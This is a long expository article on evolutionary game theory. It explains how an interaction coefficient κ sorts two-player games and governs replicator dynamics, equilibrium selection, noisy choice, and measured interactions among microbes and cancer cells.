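In a harmony game cooperating is the dominant strategy, so the players face no dilemma. κ is zero along the diagonal T + S = 1, which runs from the top left to the bottom right and passes only through harmony games and prisoner's dilemmas. Every stag hunt lies below the diagonal and every snowdrift game above it. κ therefore has one sign throughout the stag hunt region and the opposite sign throughout the snowdrift region, but it takes both signs in the harmony and prisoner's dilemma regions, which the diagonal cuts in half.

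Donation games lie on the diagonal because they have no interaction term. This explains why, as *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (Requejo-Martínez, 2013) shows, prisoner's dilemmas and harmony games are the only possible games when animals interact in pairs and the effects on their fitness are additive. In a snowdrift game or a stag hunt, the effect of one animal's choice depends on the other's.

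Hawk–dove games, with doves as the cooperators, fall on another straight line. Their rescaled payoffs are T = 1 + V/C and S = 1 − V/C, which always add up to 2. When the prize V is tiny compared with C, T and S are both close to 1. As V/C grows, T rises and S falls, and the game crosses into the prisoner's dilemma region at V = C. The rescaled κ is −1/4 on both sides of that boundary.

The narrow lane lies outside the part of the map sampled above. Giving way is the cooperative choice, because two drivers who both give way do better than two who block each other. R is therefore 1, S is 2, T is 4 and P is 0. A driver who gives way to one who drives on earns more than each driver earns when both give way. In a snowdrift game S is less than R, so someone who shovels alone does worse than someone who shares the work. Choosing a side of the road cannot be placed on the map, because its two matched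 outcomes are equally good and R − P is zero.

### Prisoner's dilemmas with opposite κ

When two players who know nothing about each other play a prisoner's dilemma once, it makes no difference which side of the diagonal the game is on. Böörs and colleagues left open whether it matters in repeated play, but *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) had already made the same distinction and shown one setting in which it matters a great deal.

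They call a prisoner's dilemma offensive if defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, and defensive if it gains more against a defector. In the dilemma with c = 1.2, defecting gains 0.2 against a cooperator and 0.5 against a defector, so the game is defensive. In the one with c = 1.5, defecting gains 0.5 against a cooperator and 0.2 against a defector, so the game is offensive. κ is positive in a defensive dilemma and negative in an offensive one.

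In Heller and Mohlin's model, members of a very large population meet at random and are unlikely to meet the same partner again. Before choosing, each player sees a small sample of the partner's past actions toward others. A few committed members follow fixed rules regardless of their payoffs. Heller and Mohlin look for perfect equilibria, here meaning those that remain as the share of committed members shrinks to zero.

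In an offensive dilemma, the only such equilibrium is for everyone to defect, however many past actions the players see. The gain from defecting is largest against a cooperator, and a partner with a good record is more likely to cooperate, so players have the strongest reason to exploit the partners with the best records. Partners therefore treat someone who always defects better than someone who sometimes cooperates, so cooperating is never worthwhile.

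In a defensive dilemma, defecting gains most against partners who are likely to defect, so players have more reason to defect against a partner with a bad record. Cooperation can then last if players see at least two of each partner's past actions. Everyone cooperates with a partner whose sample shows no defections and defects against one whose sample shows two or more. If the sample shows one defection, only some players defect. Their share adjusts until the immediate gain from defecting against such a partner equals the loss from being treated worse by future partners.

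These results assume that players judge a partner only by the sample they see and ignore the date and their own history. Without that restriction, Heller and Mohlin show only that full cooperation cannot last in an offensive dilemma, not that everyone must defect.

The result also depends on what the players can see. The sign of κ is decisive when they know what a partner did but not to whom. Suppose instead that for each sampled encounter they learn what both people did, or only whether both cooperated. With at least two sampled encounters, cooperation can then last exactly when the gain from defecting alone is less than half the loss it causes a cooperative partner. In the dilemma with c = 1.5, the defector gains 0.5 and the cooperator loses 1.2, so cooperation can last even though κ is negative. If players see only how the partner treated people who cooperated, cooperation is possible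 in every prisoner's dilemma.

### The safer match and the better match

A coordination game has two matched equilibria, and κ cannot determine which one is safer or has the higher payoff, because the interaction term adds the same amount to both.

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced a measure of safety called risk dominance. Szabó and Borsos describe it as choosing the strategy that earns more on average against an opponent equally likely to play either one. Then A earns (a + b)/2 on average and B earns (c + d)/2, so A's average payoff minus B's is 2h. The risk-dominant equilibrium is therefore for both players to choose A if h is positive and B if h is negative.

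The other criterion is payoff dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is better for both players. The difference between the two matched payoffs is

a − d = (m + h + g + κ) − (m − h − g + κ) = 2(h + g).

The payoff-dominant equilibrium depends on the sign of h + g, so the cross coefficient can change which equilibrium is payoff-dominant even though it does not affect best replies.

In the stag hunt, the two criteria select different equilibria. Against a partner who is equally likely to do either, hunting the stag earns 2 on average and hunting hares earns 2.5, so hares are the safer choice. But h + g is 1, and two stag hunters each earn 2 points more than two hare hunters. The mixed point is 2/3, so a hunter should go after the stag only if she is more than two-thirds sure the other will. Harsanyi and Selten recommended the payoff-dominant equilibrium in such cases in 1988, but Harsanyi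 switched to risk dominance in 1995. Which equilibrium people reach depends on how they revise their choices and how often they make mistakes.

In the stag hunt, the potential is highest at the risk-dominant equilibrium. It equals 2h + κ = 0.25 if both hunt the stag, −κ = −0.75 if they differ, and −2h + κ = 1.25 if both hunt hares. The potentials of the two matched outcomes always differ by 4h. Szabó and Borsos call the equilibrium with the highest potential the preferred one. On the map of T and S, mutual cooperation is preferred within the stag hunt region if S is greater than T − 1. The boundary S = T − 1 is the diagonal on which h is zero, and it crosses the diagonal on which κ is zero at a right angle.

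A small change to the stag hunt shows that the players' incentives depend little on which outcome has the higher payoffs. Suppose a landowner gives each hunter 3 points whenever the other hunter hunts hares. The payoffs become a = 4, b = 3, c = 3 and d = 5. The values of h and κ do not change, so neither do the best replies, the mixed point or the risk-dominant equilibrium. But g falls from 1.25 to −0.25, and two hare hunters now earn more than two stag hunters.

 

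*Interplay of Elementary Interactions Causing Social Traps in Evolutionary Games* (2020) notes that changing the cross-dependent part of a game can change which outcome has the highest payoff without changing any player's incentives. In games without an interaction term, one can always choose that part so that the equilibrium has a lower payoff than every other matched outcome.

The sign of h + g also separates a prisoner's dilemma from a game called Deadlock. In the dilemma with c = 1.2, adding 1.1 to whatever a player earns against a defector gives b = 0.6 and d = 1.1. Defecting is still dominant by the same margins, and a player still earns the most by defecting against a cooperator. But two defectors now earn 1.1 each and two cooperators earn 1 each, so the players do better if both defect than if both cooperate. The change lowers h + g from 0.5 to −0.05.

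In an anti-coordination game, the potential is −κ at both pure equilibria, so h cannot favour either of them and affects only the mixed point. In hawk–dove, x* is V/C, so the game with a prize of 2 and an injury of 6 has its mixed point at one-third hawks.

### What a ranking of the payoffs can and cannot show

Many game theorists classify games by how the payoffs rank, not by their size, and would object that a single coefficient groups together clearly different games. Choosing a side of the road and the stag hunt both have a positive κ that outweighs h, but only the hunters risk anything by aiming for the best outcome. The narrow lane and hawk–dove are both anti-coordination games, but a driver who gives way to another is better off than if both had waited, while a dove who meets a hawk is worse off than if both had been doves.

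Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer published the best-known classification of this kind in 1966. They ranked each player's four payoffs from 1 to 4, which yields 78 different games if those that differ only in the names of players or strategies count as the same. For each game they worked out a "natural outcome". Players use dominant strategies if they have them. If neither player has a dominant strategy but there is a single Pareto-efficient outcome (one that no other outcome improves on for both), they go to that outcome. Otherwise, each picks the strategy whose worst payoff is highest. Rapoport and Guyer then grouped the games by whether this outcome is an equilibrium and whether a dissatisfied player could upset it.

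Avrashi, Givon and Fischer (2025), in *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives*, extended the scheme to games with tied payoffs, which brings the total to 726. Their groups separate some games that comparing κ with h puts together. The stag hunt is "absolutely stable" because one outcome gives both players their highest payoff. Hawk–dove, also called chicken, is "non-stable" because when both players are cautious, each wants to switch strategy. The prisoner's dilemma belongs to a group of only two games.

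The objection succeeds against κ on its own. It fails against the three coefficients h, g and κ together, which contain everything in the ranking. There are six ways to compare two of the four payoffs, and each difference is twice a sum or difference of two coefficients:

- a − c = 2(h + κ) and b − d = 2(h − κ)
- a − b = 2(g + κ) and c − d = 2(g − κ)
- a − d = 2(h + g) and b − c = 2(h − g)

The sign of a sum or difference depends on the sign of whichever number is larger in size. A strict ranking of the payoffs therefore determines the order of the coefficients by size and the signs of the two largest. It does not determine the sign of the smallest, because reversing that sign leaves all six comparisons between payoffs unchanged. The count is consistent with this, since six orders of size and four combinations of signs for the two largest make 24 cases, the number of ways to rank four payoffs.

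In this comparison of the familiar games, A is always the strategy with the better matched outcome. In their review of the standard games, Böörs and colleagues call the game with the narrow lane's payoff ranking Leader. In a variant called Hero, the player who departs from the cautious choice gains less than the player who sticks to it.

| game | ranking | largest | next | smallest, sign open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
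| prisoner's dilemma | c > a > d > b | g, positive | h, negative | κ |
| stag hunt | a > c > d > b | g, positive | κ, positive | h |
| snowdrift or hawk–dove | c > a > b > d | g, positive | κ, negative | h |
| Leader | c > b > a > d | κ, negative | g, positive | h |
| Hero | b > c > a > d | κ, negative | h, positive | g |

A ranking of the payoffs does not determine the entries in the last column. In a prisoner's dilemma, it does not determine the sign of κ, on which cooperation depends in Heller and Mohlin's model. In a stag hunt, it does not determine the sign of h, and therefore which equilibrium is risk-dominant. According to Böörs and colleagues, a later ordinal classification by Robinson and Goforth (2003) assumes that strategic play changes only when the order of preferences changes. The two prisoner's dilemmas with opposite signs of κ are a counterexample, since their payoffs have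 the same order.

Avrashi and colleagues acknowledge the problem for the stag hunt. Their example has payoffs a = 4, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2, for which h is zero and neither equilibrium is safer. Replacing either the 4 with 100 or the 1 with −100 preserves the ranking, and all three games are "absolutely stable". But the first change raises h to 24, so a hunter should go after the stag even if the other is just over 1 per cent likely to do the same. The second lowers h to −25.25, so the hunter would need to be about 99 per cent sure of the other.

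Their own remedy is to ask how likely a player thinks it is that the other will choose the same strategy as she does. If she believes this probability is the same whichever strategy she picks, she should compare the strategies' expected payoffs, weighting each matched payoff by that probability and each mismatched payoff by one minus it. In the three stag hunts, hunting stag becomes the better choice once the probability passes 0.5, 0.02 and 0.98 respectively.

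In terms of the coefficients, this threshold is 1/2 − h/(2g), provided that A has the better matched outcome. It does not depend on κ, because the interaction term depends only on whether the players match, and a player who thinks a match is equally likely whatever she does expects the same amount from that term either way. The two prisoner's dilemmas with opposite κ both have a threshold of about 0.63. Avrashi and colleagues cite experiments in which such beliefs predicted people's choices in prisoner's dilemmas and in chicken. If people reason this way, κ will not explain their choices. Best-reply analysis instead assumes that the other player's choice is already settled and that one's own choice is no evidence about it.

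Payoffs are also harder to measure than to rank. Someone may know that a country would prefer a truce to a war without knowing by how much. But finding the sign of κ, which is the sign of (a + d) − (b + c), does not always require measurement. A ranking leaves the sign open only if the highest and lowest payoffs are both in matched outcomes or both in mismatched ones. This is true of 8 of the 24 rankings, all of them dominance games. In the other 16, which include every coordination and anti-coordination game, the ranking determines the sign.

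## What the sign does in an evolving population

As a successful strategy spreads through a population, it changes the mix of strategies that made it successful. The standard description of this process is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published in 1978. It applies to populations so large that chance has no effect. Traulsen and Hauert (2009) interpret it in two ways in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*. In the genetic interpretation, payoffs are rates of reproduction and offspring inherit their parent's strategy. In the cultural interpretation, people copy others who are doing better, with a probability proportional to the expected gain.

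### From payoffs to changing shares

Each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. The average consists of x parts of A's payoff and 1 − x parts of B's, so A's payoff exceeds it by 1 − x times A's advantage over B. The share x therefore changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × A's advantage.

A's advantage is 2h + 2κ(2x − 1). This is a straight line in x with slope 4κ, and it crosses zero at x*, so it equals 4κ(x − x*). Putting this into the equation gives

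dx/dt = 4κ·x(1 − x)(x − x*).

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when everyone plays the same strategy, because nobody can inherit or copy a strategy that has no players. It is positive at every other share, so the direction of change depends only on the sign of κ and on whether x is above or below x*.

- **κ positive, x* between 0 and 1.** Above x* the share of A rises until everyone plays A, and below x* it falls until nobody does.
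- **κ negative, x* between 0 and 1.** The share of A falls when it is above x* and rises when it is below, so the population settles at x* from any mixed start.
- **x* outside 0 to 1.** The share of A moves in one direction throughout, and one strategy takes over. These are the dominance games.

If κ is zero, there is no x*, and the equation becomes dx/dt = 2h·x(1 − x), so the sign of h determines which strategy takes over.

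In a dominance game, κ still affects how the dominant strategy takes over. In the prisoner's dilemma with the encyclopedia's scores, κ is positive, and the advantage of confessing doubles as confessing spreads. In the version with a score of 6 for confessing alone, κ is negative, and the advantage shrinks by a third as confessing spreads, but confessing still takes over.

### Two populations followed through time

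The stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2 has κ = 0.75 and x* = 2/3. Hawk–dove with a prize of 2 and an injury of 6 has κ = −0.75 and x* = 1/3. The table shows the percentage of stag hunters or hawks in populations with different starting points. In one unit of time, a payoff advantage of 1 multiplies the ratio of the two strategies by e, about 2.7.

| time | stag hunters, from 60% | stag hunters, from 70% | hawks, from 10% | hawks, from 90% |
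|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 38 | 77 | 23 | 51 |
| 4 | 3 | 91 | 30 | 37 |
| 6 | under 0.1 | 98 | 32 | 34 |

If 60 per cent of a population hunts stag, a stag hunter earns 2.4 on average and a hare hunter earns 2.6, so stag hunting declines, and its payoff falls further as it does. At 70 per cent, stag hunters earn 2.8 and hare hunters earn 2.7, so stag hunting spreads until nearly everyone does it. The population need not reach the better outcome, and in the first case its average payoff falls from 2.48 to 2 as stag hunting disappears. *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space* (Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok, 2005) gives a similar example, in which matching on A gives a payoff of 2, matching on B gives 1 and a mismatch gives nothing. If fewer than a third start with A, everyone ends up with B.

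The share of hawks moves toward one-third whether it starts above or below. When hawks make up 10 per cent of the population, they earn 1.6 and doves earn 0.9. At 90 per cent, hawks mostly fight each other and earn −1.6, while doves earn 0.1. This result requires all the animals to belong to one population, since two populations that meet only each other behave differently.

Near x*, the gap between the population and x* changes at a rate of 4κx*(1 − x*) times the gap. In the stag hunt this factor is 3 × 2/9 = +0.67, so the gap doubles in about one unit of time. In hawk–dove it is −0.67, so the gap halves in the same time.

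The sign of κ also determines whether a temporary incentive can have a lasting effect. Suppose a village pays 1 point to everyone who hunts stag. This raises h to 0.25 and lowers x* to 1/3, so the population that started at 60 per cent moves upwards. Once it passes two-thirds, after about a third of a unit of time, the village can stop paying, because stag hunting will continue to spread without help. In the hawk–dove game, a fine of 0.5 for playing hawk lowers the stable share of hawks from 1/3 to 1/6, but the share returns to 1/3 once the fine ends. Zino, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection in Replicator Equations Using Adaptive-Gain Control*, design incentives that adjust as the population changes. They point out that permanently changing the payoffs may be unaffordable and, where help is needed only during a transition, unnecessary.

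### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Maynard Smith and Price introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare mutant can invade once almost everyone uses it. A strategy is stable if it earns more against itself than any mutant earns against it. If some mutant earns just as much against it, the strategy must earn more against that mutant than the mutant earns against itself.

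In the stag hunt, both strategies are stable against a lone player of the other strategy. A lone hare hunter among stag hunters earns 3 while the others earn 4, and a lone stag hunter among hare hunters earns 0 while the others earn 2. Neither strategy is stable in hawk–dove, because a lone dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks earn −2, and a lone hawk among doves earns 2 while the doves earn 1.

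The remaining candidate is the mixed strategy of playing hawk with probability x*. Every strategy earns the same against it, so only the second part of the test matters. Against a mutant that plays hawk with probability q, the mixed strategy earns more than the mutant does against its own kind by

−4κ(q − x*)².

The mixed strategy earns more against any mutant than the mutant earns against itself if κ is negative, and less if κ is positive. In hawk–dove, where κ is negative, the mixed strategy earns −2/3 against a pure hawk, while pure hawks earn −2 against each other. When drivers choose a side of the road, κ is positive, and drivers who toss a coin cannot keep out mutants who always keep left. Two such mutants always meet safely, while a mutant and a coin-tosser do so only half the time.

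Zino and colleagues note that the evolutionarily stable strategies match the rest points to which the replicator equation returns a population after a small disturbance. This match applies to the population's average behaviour, and individuals may differ. When Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok let players adopt any probability of playing hawk, and left out mutation, the population kept a broad range of probabilities, whose final spread depended on the initial one. Only the average settled at the prize divided by the injury.

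### What sets the resting place and the speed

The mixed point depends on the payoffs only through the ratio h/κ. Doubling every payoff doubles both h and κ, so x* stays the same and the population changes twice as fast. For a given x*, the size of κ therefore sets the speed. For example, a hawk–dove population with a prize of 4 and an injury of 12 settles at one-third hawks, as it does with a prize of 2 and an injury of 6, but in half the time.

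Changing one payoff usually changes both κ and the rate at which the population returns to equilibrium after a small deviation. In hawk–dove, κ is −C/8 for an injury C, and the rate is V(1 − V/C)/2 for a prize V. With a prize of 2, raising the injury from 6 to 12 doubles the size of κ but raises the rate only from 0.67 to 0.83. The rate stays below 1 however severe the injury, because hawks become so rare that selection has little variation to act on.

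Multiplying every payoff by −1 changes the signs of both h and κ. The mixed point stays the same, but the population moves in the opposite direction from every starting share. If the stag hunt's payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2 were losses, populations starting at 60 and 70 per cent would both settle at two-thirds. This reversed stag hunt has the same h and κ as hawk–dove with A standing for dove. The doves' share in the table therefore follows the stag hunters' path in reverse, passing through 77 per cent as it falls from 90 to 70.

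The cross coefficient g appears nowhere in the equation, so it does not affect the population's course.

### When the population moves in steps

The replicator equation assumes that shares and payoffs adjust to each other continuously. But annual plants reproduce once a year, and commuters may all respond today to yesterday's traffic. When differing is rewarded, a large response to an earlier mixture can carry the population past x*.

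The simplest version in discrete steps is

next x = x + 4κ·x(1 − x)(x − x*),

with payoffs counted per step. Near x*, each step multiplies the gap by 1 + 4κx*(1 − x*). If κ is positive this multiplier is above 1, so the population moves away from x* as before. If κ is negative there are several possibilities, depending on the size of 4|κ|x*(1 − x*), where |κ| is the size of κ without its sign:

- Below 1, the population approaches x* from one side. In the hawk–dove example the value is 0.67, and each step removes two-thirds of a small gap.
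- Between 1 and 2, it jumps over x* at each step but lands closer every time.
- Above 2, it lands further away every time, and x* is no longer stable.

The stability limit is therefore |κ| = 1/(2x*(1 − x*)). It is lowest at x* = 1/2, where κ must stay above −2.

Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, applied this rule to the map of games with R = 1 and P = 0. They found that every population settled down, as it does in continuous time, inside the square that most studies use, with T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1. The stability limit explains why. In a snowdrift game, x* becomes unstable when 4|κ|x*(1 − x*) reaches 2, but this quantity equals S(T − 1)/(S + T − 1), which never exceeds 1/2 in that square.

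Outside the square, when T = S, the mixed point loses stability once both reach about 4.56. At T = S = 5, x* is 56 per cent. A population that starts with 60 per cent cooperators moves to 50, 62, 48 and 65 per cent over the next four steps, and ends up alternating between about 42 and 71 per cent. As T and S rise further, Vilone and colleagues found cycles of four steps, then longer cycles, and then chaos, in which two populations with almost identical starting shares soon follow unrelated paths.

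These results depend heavily on how the population updates. In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024) compared three update rules that all reduce to the replicator equation when the steps are tiny. In their game, players get a positive payoff for differing and zero for matching.

| rule | how shares change in one step | what strong anti-coordination does |
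|---|---|---|
| imitation | players copy better-paid others with probability proportional to the gain | can destabilise x* only if it lies between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| reproduction | each type multiplies by 1 plus its payoff | never destabilises x* |
| exponential weights, a learning algorithm | each strategy's weight multiplies by e raised to its payoff | always destabilises x* in the end |

Under imitation, the rule Vilone and colleagues used, a mixed point below 1/3 or above 2/3 is stable at every step size for which the model is meaningful, because steps large enough to destabilise it would also push some populations below 0 or above 100 per cent. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos proved that chaos occurs for mixed points between about 0.44 and 0.56 when the steps are large enough.

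Reproduction avoids overshooting because a type's new share is its old share multiplied by its growth and divided by the population's average growth. Higher stakes also raise that average, which shortens the step. Near x*, the multiplier is 1/(1 + 4|κ|x*(1 − x*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This model therefore gives no reason to expect cycles among types that breed in proportion to their payoffs. Cycles are more plausible among people or algorithms that respond strongly to recent results, and Vilone and colleagues suggested testing for them with human volunteers.

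Exponential weights have the same stability limit as imitation. In hawk–dove with a prize of 8 and an injury of 24, the mixed point is still one-third, but 4|κ|x*(1 − x*) is 2.67, which is above the limit, and hawks alternate between about 5 and 62 per cent of the population. Kryzhevich, Zhang and Chmara (2024) studied the game under exponential weights in *Bifurcations and invariant sets for a family of replicator maps*, and proved that chaotic orbits appear at high enough stakes unless the prize is exactly half the injury. When it is exactly half, almost every population ends up alternating between two shares of hawks, however high the stakes.

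The two shares of hawks average one-third because the average share over any cycle under exponential weights is x*. Each step multiplies the ratio of hawks to doves by e raised to the hawks' advantage. The ratio returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so the advantages add up to zero. Since the advantage is proportional to the distance from x*, the shares average x*. Under imitation, each advantage is also weighted by x(1 − x), which measures how mixed the population is, so the cycle between 42 and 71 per cent averages slightly more than its x*. *Deciphering chaos in evolutionary games* (2021) uses a weighting of this kind to interpret periodic and chaotic orbits in terms of the game.

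### Measuring κ in living populations

Dividing the replicator equation by x(1 − x) gives a way to measure κ. The left side becomes the rate of change of ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the ratio of A to B, and the right side becomes 4κ(x − x*), which is linear in x. An experimenter can mix the two types in several proportions, let them grow, and plot A's growth rate minus B's against A's share. The slope of the line is 4κ, and it crosses zero at x*. If the line falls through zero, x* is a stable mixture, and if it rises through zero, x* is a threshold. If it does not cross zero between x = 0 and x = 1, one type takes over.

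Suppose type A rises from 20 to 30 per cent of one culture in a day and falls from 80 to 75 per cent of another. The logarithm of the ratio of A to the other type rises by 0.54 in the first culture and falls by 0.29 in the second. Plotting these changes at the midpoints, 25 and 77.5 per cent, gives a slope of about −1.6 per day, so κ is about −0.4 per day and the mixed point is near 59 per cent.

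In 2009, Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden grew two strains of yeast together, one that makes the enzyme invertase and a "cheater" strain they had created that does not. Yeast prefers simple sugars, but it can live on sucrose by using invertase to break the sucrose down outside the cell. Making the enzyme takes energy, and according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a producing cell captures only about 1 per cent of the resulting sugar, while the rest diffuses away to nearby cells. In most cases the cultures converged to an equilibrium in which both strains survived, as they would in a snowdrift game.

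Leaking sugar alone does not explain the stable mixture of strains. If growth were proportional to sugar, the yeast would be playing a donation game, and one strain would take over. Growth must also have diminishing returns to sugar, which would arise if extra sugar helped a starving cell more than a well-fed one.

Antibiotic-resistant bacteria can create the same pattern when they resist by making an enzyme that destroys the drug, since the enzyme also protects sensitive neighbours. *Spatial segregation and cooperation in radially expanding microbial colonies under antibiotic stress* converted the change in a colony's composition into an equivalent difference in growth rates and compared this difference across starting mixtures. Selection for resistance was strongest when the drug concentration was high and resistant cells were rare. The advantage of resistance therefore shrank as resistant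 cells became more common, which indicates a negative κ.

Cancer researchers have adopted the method to study drug resistance. Earlier models had assumed the payoffs between tumour cells, but as *The Contribution of Evolutionary Game Theory to Understanding and Treating Cancer* explains, Kaznatcheev and colleagues estimated them from growth in the laboratory. They mixed lung-cancer cells sensitive to the drug alectinib with resistant ones and grew the mixtures under four conditions, with and without the drug and with and without fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell found in tumours. *The 2019 mathematical oncology roadmap* reports that the growth rate of resistant cells changed linearly with the proportion of sensitive ones. For each type, the two payoffs are the values of a fitted line when the population is all sensitive and when it is all resistant.

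The type of game changed with the conditions. One game was Leader, an anti-coordination game in which sensitive and resistant cells coexist. With the drug and fibroblasts present, the game was Deadlock, in which resistant cells always win, according to the Cleveland Clinic. The drug and fibroblasts thus removed the stable mixture as well as favouring one type of cell. The names alone are not enough to tell whether κ also changed sign, because κ can be positive or negative in Deadlock.

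A 2026 breast cancer study, *A novel combination therapy for ER+ breast cancer suppresses drug resistance*, used the same assay with three-dimensional cultures, which resemble tumours more closely. The researchers labelled resistant and sensitive cells with different fluorescent proteins and seeded them in populations that were 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent resistant. They measured growth without treatment, with doxorubicin, with disulfiram, and with both drugs.

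*The balance between intrinsic and ecological fitness reveals hidden regimes* describes a common test for interactions, which compares how fast each type grows alone with how fast it grows in an equal mixture. A change in one type's growth does not reveal the sign of κ, because it could come entirely from g, so both types must be measured. If each type's growth rate changes linearly with its share of the population, κ is half the sum of the growth rates the two types lose by being mixed. If A grows at 0.5 alone and 0.65 in the mixture, and B at 0.6 alone and 0.62 in the mixture, then κ = (−0.15 − 0.02)/2 = −0.085, and A ends up as 59 per cent of the population even though it grows more slowly alone.

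Positive κ is harder to observe outside the laboratory because it removes the mixtures that would reveal it. Bayer, Gatenby and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination games in cancer*, argue that whichever type establishes itself first in a tumour may exclude the other, so the alternatives would appear as differences between patients. Their candidates include lung cancers with mutations in either the EGFR or the KRAS gene, which seem to be mutually exclusive. But this pattern could also arise if having both mutations harms a single cell, regardless of its neighbours. To show coordination, an experiment would have to find that an EGFR-mutant cell does worse among KRAS-mutant cells than those cells do, and vice versa. Finding one type at a tumour's edge and another in its interior is also weak evidence, since the two places may favour different cells.

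### When the curves are not straight

When the entries in a payoff table are fixed, A's advantage is always a straight line in x. Measured curves often bend, and a straight line can then be misleading, as it is for the yeast. Suppose, for illustration, that growth is the square root of the sugar a cell receives, that producers capture 1 per cent of the sugar they make, and that making the enzyme lowers growth by 0.02. The producers' advantage is then 0.08 when they are very rare, zero when they are 6 per cent of the population, −0.013 when they are half of it and −0.015 when they are nearly the whole population.

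A straight line drawn between the two ends has the correct negative slope, but it puts the mixed point at 84 per cent instead of 6. An experimenter who tried only mixtures with at least half producers would do worse, because the advantage is nearly flat over that range and a straight line would suggest that cheaters take over completely.

The sign of the slope is still useful where the curve crosses zero. A population is stable at a crossing where the curve falls and moves away from one where it rises, so a quarter of the local slope can replace κ there. But a curve that bends enough can cross zero more than once, and then no single κ describes the population. Experiments therefore need several intermediate mixtures as well as the two extremes.

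Bayer and colleagues make growth nonlinear in their tumour model by raising each type's share to a power. With a power of 2, coordination rates of 0.25 and 0.17, and zero for mismatches, each type in an equal mixture grows at a quarter of the rate it would have alone, compared with half if growth were linear. If we leave out cell death and mutation, the share the faster type needs to take over rises from 40 to 45 per cent. The game still has two uniform outcomes, but mixed tumours grow more slowly than in the linear model.

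Another problem, besides curvature, is that growth can depend on the number of cells. A 2026 reanalysis of the lung-cancer data, *Which evolutionary game-theoretic model best captures NSCLC dynamics?*, captured the growth of both cell types with a model of two competing populations in which the drug's effect depends on their ratio. In that model, alectinib strengthened competition between unlike cells relative to that between like cells. Other things being equal, this lowers b and c relative to a and d and so raises κ.

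The difference matters for adaptive therapy, in which doctors adjust or pause a drug so that drug-sensitive cells survive and hold back resistant ones. When researchers tried this with alectinib in mice with lung cancer, it was no better than the alternative, contrary to their hypothesis. Their 2026 paper, *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer*, cites the laboratory measurements as conceptual support for timing treatment by the game the cells play.

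## How the size matters when choices are noisy

In the replicator equation, doubling both h and κ doesn't move the mixed point and only makes the population change faster. Size matters more when players sometimes choose the strategy that has the lower payoff. The payoff they lose by doing so grows with κ, so the effect of κ depends on its size relative to the noise.

### The logit rule

Under the logit rule, a player chooses A with probability

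1/(1 + e^(−D/K)),

where D is A's payoff advantage over B and K is the noise, measured in the same unit as the payoffs. If the strategies pay the same, each has a probability of 1/2. A player picks the better strategy 73 per cent of the time if its advantage equals K, and 88 per cent of the time if its advantage is twice K. When K is close to zero she almost always plays the best reply, and when K is very large she might as well toss a coin.

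The noise can represent mistakes, or private reasons that an outside observer cannot see. In the quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, each player's choice probabilities are noisy best replies to everyone else's.

In a large population, D = 2h + 2κ(2x − 1). Let M = 2x − 1 be A's lead, which runs from −1 when everyone plays B to 1 when everyone plays A. (The capital letter distinguishes it from the constant m in the payoff formula.) The population is in equilibrium when the share who play A equals the probability of choosing A:

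x = 1/(1 + e^(−2(h + κM)/K)).

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives

M = tanh((h + κM)/K).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at zero. The cross coefficient g has again dropped out.

### One equilibrium or three

Suppose first that h is zero, as when drivers choose a side of the road. An even split is then always an equilibrium. If A gains a small lead M, the players respond with a lead of about κM/K. When κ is less than K, this response is smaller than M, and the lead shrinks to zero. When κ is greater than K, the lead grows until the curve flattens out. There are therefore three equilibria if κ exceeds K and one otherwise.

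| κ/K | equilibrium shares of A |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | 50% |
| 1.1 | 25%, 50%, 75% |
| 1.5 | 7%, 50%, 93% |
| 2 | 2%, 50%, 98% |

For the drivers, κ is 1/2, so a convention can last only if the noise level K is below 1/2. At K = 1/4, 98 per cent of drivers keep to the customary side.

If h is not zero, κ must still exceed K, but that is no longer enough. Three equilibria exist only if the absolute value of h is less than

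κr − K·artanh(r), with r = √(1 − K/κ),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, h is −0.25 and κ is 0.75. At K = 0.25 the equilibrium shares of stag hunters are 0.03, 76 and 98 per cent. The middle one is the threshold that a population must pass to reach the stag equilibrium, and noise has raised it from 67 per cent. Once K passes about 0.32, less than half of κ, the stag equilibrium disappears and only hare hunting remains.

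With a negative κ there is exactly one equilibrium for any h and K, because the right side of the equation falls as M rises while the left side increases. Noise moves this equilibrium towards an even split. In hawk–dove with a prize of 2 and an injury of 6, the share of hawks is 33 per cent without noise, 38 per cent at K = 0.25 and 43 per cent at K = 1. The population does not always settle at the equilibrium. If h is zero and everybody responds at once to the previous mixture, a negative κ larger in size than K makes the population jump back and forth across the even split.

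The same equation appears in economics, in Brock and Durlauf's *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (2001). They studied people who choose between two options and want to conform to others, with logistic noise representing the private part of each person's tastes. They showed that several equilibria exist when the social interaction exceeds a threshold, which is κ = K in the symbols used here if the options are otherwise equally attractive. Above the threshold, two towns whose residents have the same private incentives can behave very differently.

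Interactions also matter below the threshold. When h is small, the equation gives M = h/(K − κ), compared with h/K without interaction. With K = 1 and κ = 0.5, a subsidy that raises h from 0 to 0.05 produces a lead of about 0.10 instead of 0.05, because each person who responds gives others a reason to follow. Economists call this amplification a social multiplier. With κ = −1, the lead is 0.025, because people who switch to A make it less attractive to everyone else.

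### Three stag hunts with the same mixed point

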